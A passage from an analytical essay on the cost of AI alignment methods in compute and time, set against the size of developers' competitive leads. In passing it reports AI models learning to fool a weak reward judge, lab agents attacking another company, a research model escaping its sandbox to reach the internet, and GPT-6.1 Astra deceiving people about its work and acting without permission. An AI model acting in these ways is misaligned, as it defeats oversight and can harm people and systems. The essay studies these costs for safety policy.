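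If this holds generally, a developer can avoid subliminal learning with full fine-tuning, which costs little compared with an RL run. But Nief and colleagues tested small open models and harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. The result also covers only faults that pass through unrelated data. A copy can still learn sabotage from examples of sabotage too subtle for the filter to catch.

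### Whether alignment has to shape the reward

The dispute over cost is about whether alignment has to change what RL rewards or can be added afterwards. The difference in total cost between methods can be much larger when alignment changes the rewards. If RL is half of the ordinary cost, two methods applied after RL that add 1% and 3% to the ordinary cost differ by 2% in total. Two methods that multiply the cost of RL by 1.5 and 2.5 give totals of 1.25 and 1.75 times the ordinary cost, a difference of 40%.

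When to add an alignment method may depend on what the method is for. Methods that correct bad habits do well on most measurements when added at a late stage, though some misbehaviour remains in situations that resemble the original training. The best remedies during RL, such as an inoculation prompt or a repaired test, are often cheap as well. RL does not bring back a large cost gap in either case.

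Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are also meant to provide a reward for tasks that no program can check. The developer has to reward something during RL on such tasks, and if that is a weak judge's opinion, the model may learn to fool the judge, as happened in the RLAIF training runs that Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026. A debate stage added afterwards would have to train the model to stop fooling the judge and also teach it to do the task properly. That would make the stage an RL run in its own right, and *a* would no longer be small.

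The late stage stays short only if the model can learn most of its skill on tasks with automatic checks, such as mathematics and programming, and then apply it to tasks without them. Even so, its cost could grow. Chen and colleagues could run hundreds of attempts because each took half an hour on one chip. But they expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, and a developer may need many runs that long just to observe one.

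## Training cost measured as lost lead

A method passes Hubinger's test if a team can use it to train a system safely and still be ahead of its rivals. A lead is measured in time, so a method that takes 1% of the compute can fail if it delays the model by six months. A method that doubles the compute can pass if the developer has enough spare chips to finish on the same day.

### Steps that have to wait

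The delay depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Extra chips or people help only with work that a developer can split up.

InstructGPT's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, but *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that OpenAI's early alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three. Most steps needed the result of an earlier one. For example, contractors couldn't compare a model's answers until supervised fine-tuning had produced a model to write them.

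Only part of this time counts against a safe method. A developer can write prompts and demonstrations while the base model is still in pretraining, and a careless rival that wants a usable assistant needs most of the same steps. If the rival takes three months and a safer method takes nine, the developer using the safer method loses six months of lead. Leike also thought the three-month figure was a poor guide to the future. He expected the same techniques to stop working on more capable models at some point, because people would struggle to evaluate what those models do and need help from other AI systems. Developers were still building the infrastructure for that when he wrote.

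RL also causes delays. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 110,000 tokens, about the average for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, takes 37 minutes. If every training step waits for its rollouts, 1,000 steps take at least 25 days, however many chips the developer has. With rollouts of a million tokens, the same number of steps takes almost eight months. Developers can recover some of this time by overlapping the steps, as Cursor does.

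Debate lengthens the chain because the critic can't start until the solver has finished. If a critique takes as long to write as a solution, the 25 days become about 50. Debate training needs many alternative critiques, but these add no further time because the model can write them simultaneously. A developer with enough chips can therefore run most of debate's extra compute in parallel, but can't avoid the wait for the solver. Approval of each step can shorten the chain, since the agent doesn't have to finish a long task before it gets a score.

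A failed safety check delays the model by the length of another run. If an RL run takes two months and one run in three yields a model that passes, a developer who makes one attempt at a time would wait six months on average. Three simultaneous runs have a 70% chance of yielding at least one model that passes. Working in batches of three cuts the expected wait to just under three months but raises the expected number of runs from three to more than four. This works only if runs fail by chance, because a fault in the method or the base model would make all three fail.

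### The research behind a final run

Final training runs are only a small part of what developers spend on compute for research and development. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimated the split for three companies.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other spending per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
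| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. To estimate the cost of each released model's final run, Denain and Wu used their conversion from FLOP to dollars, with a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Because companies spend the money some months before a model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each year of spending to the models released in the year that began one quarter later.

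The results are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%, but this is probably too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower. Final runs probably took a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

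No such breakdown exists for a single alignment method. If a new method added $2 million to the final run and needed experiments in the same proportion as OpenAI's models did in 2024, the experiments would cost another $19 million. An established method that added $6 million to the final run and needed $6 million of tuning would then be cheaper, although comparing only final runs would make it look three times as expensive. A company's average is a crude guide to any one method, and the developer pays for most of the experiments only once. It can also run them on small models before the next base model is ready, in which case they add to its spending without reducing its lead.

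Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. MiniMax may also have saved money by copying outputs instead of methods, since Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) has better evidence about copying methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, several companies built their own reasoning models, some with several times less training compute. But even a follower who understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps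 three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep advancing meanwhile.

Alignment methods probably spread in a similar way, and the fall from nine months to three at OpenAI was the same kind of saving within one company. The first developer to make debate work at full scale would lose more of its lead than later users, because it would have to run the failed experiments and they could avoid most of them. Keeping the method secret would protect the first developer's lead, but rivals would then keep training without it. Leike thinks developers should share progress on alignment freely.

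### How big current leads are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a one-point gain takes about 26 days.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was first with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That puts OpenAI about seven weeks ahead, but the uncertainty is larger than the lead, since the interval for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, runs from 155 to 166. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the index has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks as well. A company's lead can outlast a single model's, because its own next model may take over. It can also be shorter than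 it looks if a rival is already testing something better.

The leading companies are further ahead of developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that open models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) adds that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is closer to seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two figures can differ because the best score rises in jumps. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, but GPT-5.5 Pro, released in the same week as Kimi K2.6, was almost 8 points ahead.

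The four-month estimate may be too low. Epoch AI's October figure for cyber tasks is six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public benchmarks with private ones, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

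The next table subtracts two delays, one month and six months, from these leads. The one-month delay occurs when a method adds 50% to the compute needed for an RL run that normally takes two months, and the developer has no more chips. The six-month delay is the difference between a nine-month and a three-month pipeline.

| Lead | Size | After a one-month delay | After a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
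| Best model over nearest rival, September 2026 | 7 weeks | About 3 weeks | Lost |
| Closed over open-weight models, 2026 | 4 months | 3 months | Lost |
| American over Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| GPT-4's time in first place | About 12 months | 11 months | 6 months |

OpenAI could have used the slower method during the year that GPT-4 was the leading model and still been ahead at the end of it. Today the same method would put any leading company behind its nearest rival, even if it added only 2% to the cost of training.

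### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both lost time in 2026 for reasons other than adopting an expensive alignment method. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were ready. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, then disclosed a two-week pause in RL training of OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold. Anthropic said in the same month that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

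In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the repaired environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This second pause lasted 11 days, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

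OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about half of a seven-week lead. The real loss may be smaller, because the company continued smaller training runs and evaluations in August. It may be larger, because a significant number of jobs stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

The same measures differ in how much compute and time they take. OpenAI's new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. If writing rollouts is 77% of the cost of RL, as assumed earlier, monitoring all of them adds about 15% to the cost of a run. It adds hardly any time, because the monitors run at the same time as the model. A serious alert can cause a delay, because staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Rebuilding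 the secure environments needed little training compute but held up research for weeks.

OpenAI also had a model fail its safety tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI dropped the release but hoped to start new RL runs from the same base model. It would then avoid paying for pretraining again, but it would still have lost the time spent on the failed run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

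All these delays followed security incidents or failed tests. They show that safety can take time, but they don't measure the delay that debate, amplification or any other proposal would cause.

OpenAI has since made some waiting a regular part of training. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases in some form. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and acknowledges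 that the new requirements slow releases.

If each of the two reviews took two weeks and all other work had to stop, they would use up four weeks of a seven-week lead. A method whose models are easy to inspect could then be faster overall even if it took more compute. If myopia is easier to verify than honesty, as Hubinger hoped, methods that produce myopic models would save time at every review.

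### When every developer faces the same delay

OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping development when it can't make a system safe enough, but a company that does this alone gives up its lead. Leike thought that companies in a highly competitive market can't take on a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces common standards. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He noted that the products also differed in other ways.

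If a rule requires a leader and its rival to take the same six-month step, a leader that was seven weeks ahead is still seven weeks ahead afterwards. Hubinger's test allows for this because it applies to a team or a group of teams with a lead. When the rule binds all the leading companies, the lead that matters is the group's lead over everyone else. If the rule covered only American companies, that lead would be about seven months on average instead of seven weeks, which is enough for a six-month delay but not a nine-month one. The followers might also slow down, since they learn partly by copying the leaders' methods and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

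If a rule requires evidence of safety but leaves the method open, differences in training time still matter, because the developer with the fastest safe method gains on the others. Each proposal then competes with other safe methods instead of with careless training. A rule that prescribes one method removes these differences, since every developer has to use it. Fixed costs would also take a larger share of smaller developers' budgets. Experiments costing $20 million would have taken 14% of MiniMax's yearly R&D compute budget but only 0.4% of OpenAI's in 2024.

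No such rule is in force, but some of the leading companies are discussing common standards. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for voluntary slowdowns and for shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The same article suggests that, even without a rule, Anthropic could respond to the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra by holding back its own next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. OpenAI would then lose less of its position by delaying, but either company could end the arrangement at any time.

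A binding rule would make cheating more rewarding. If every company spends six months on a required step, a company that secretly skips it gains six months, more than three times OpenAI's lead in September 2026.
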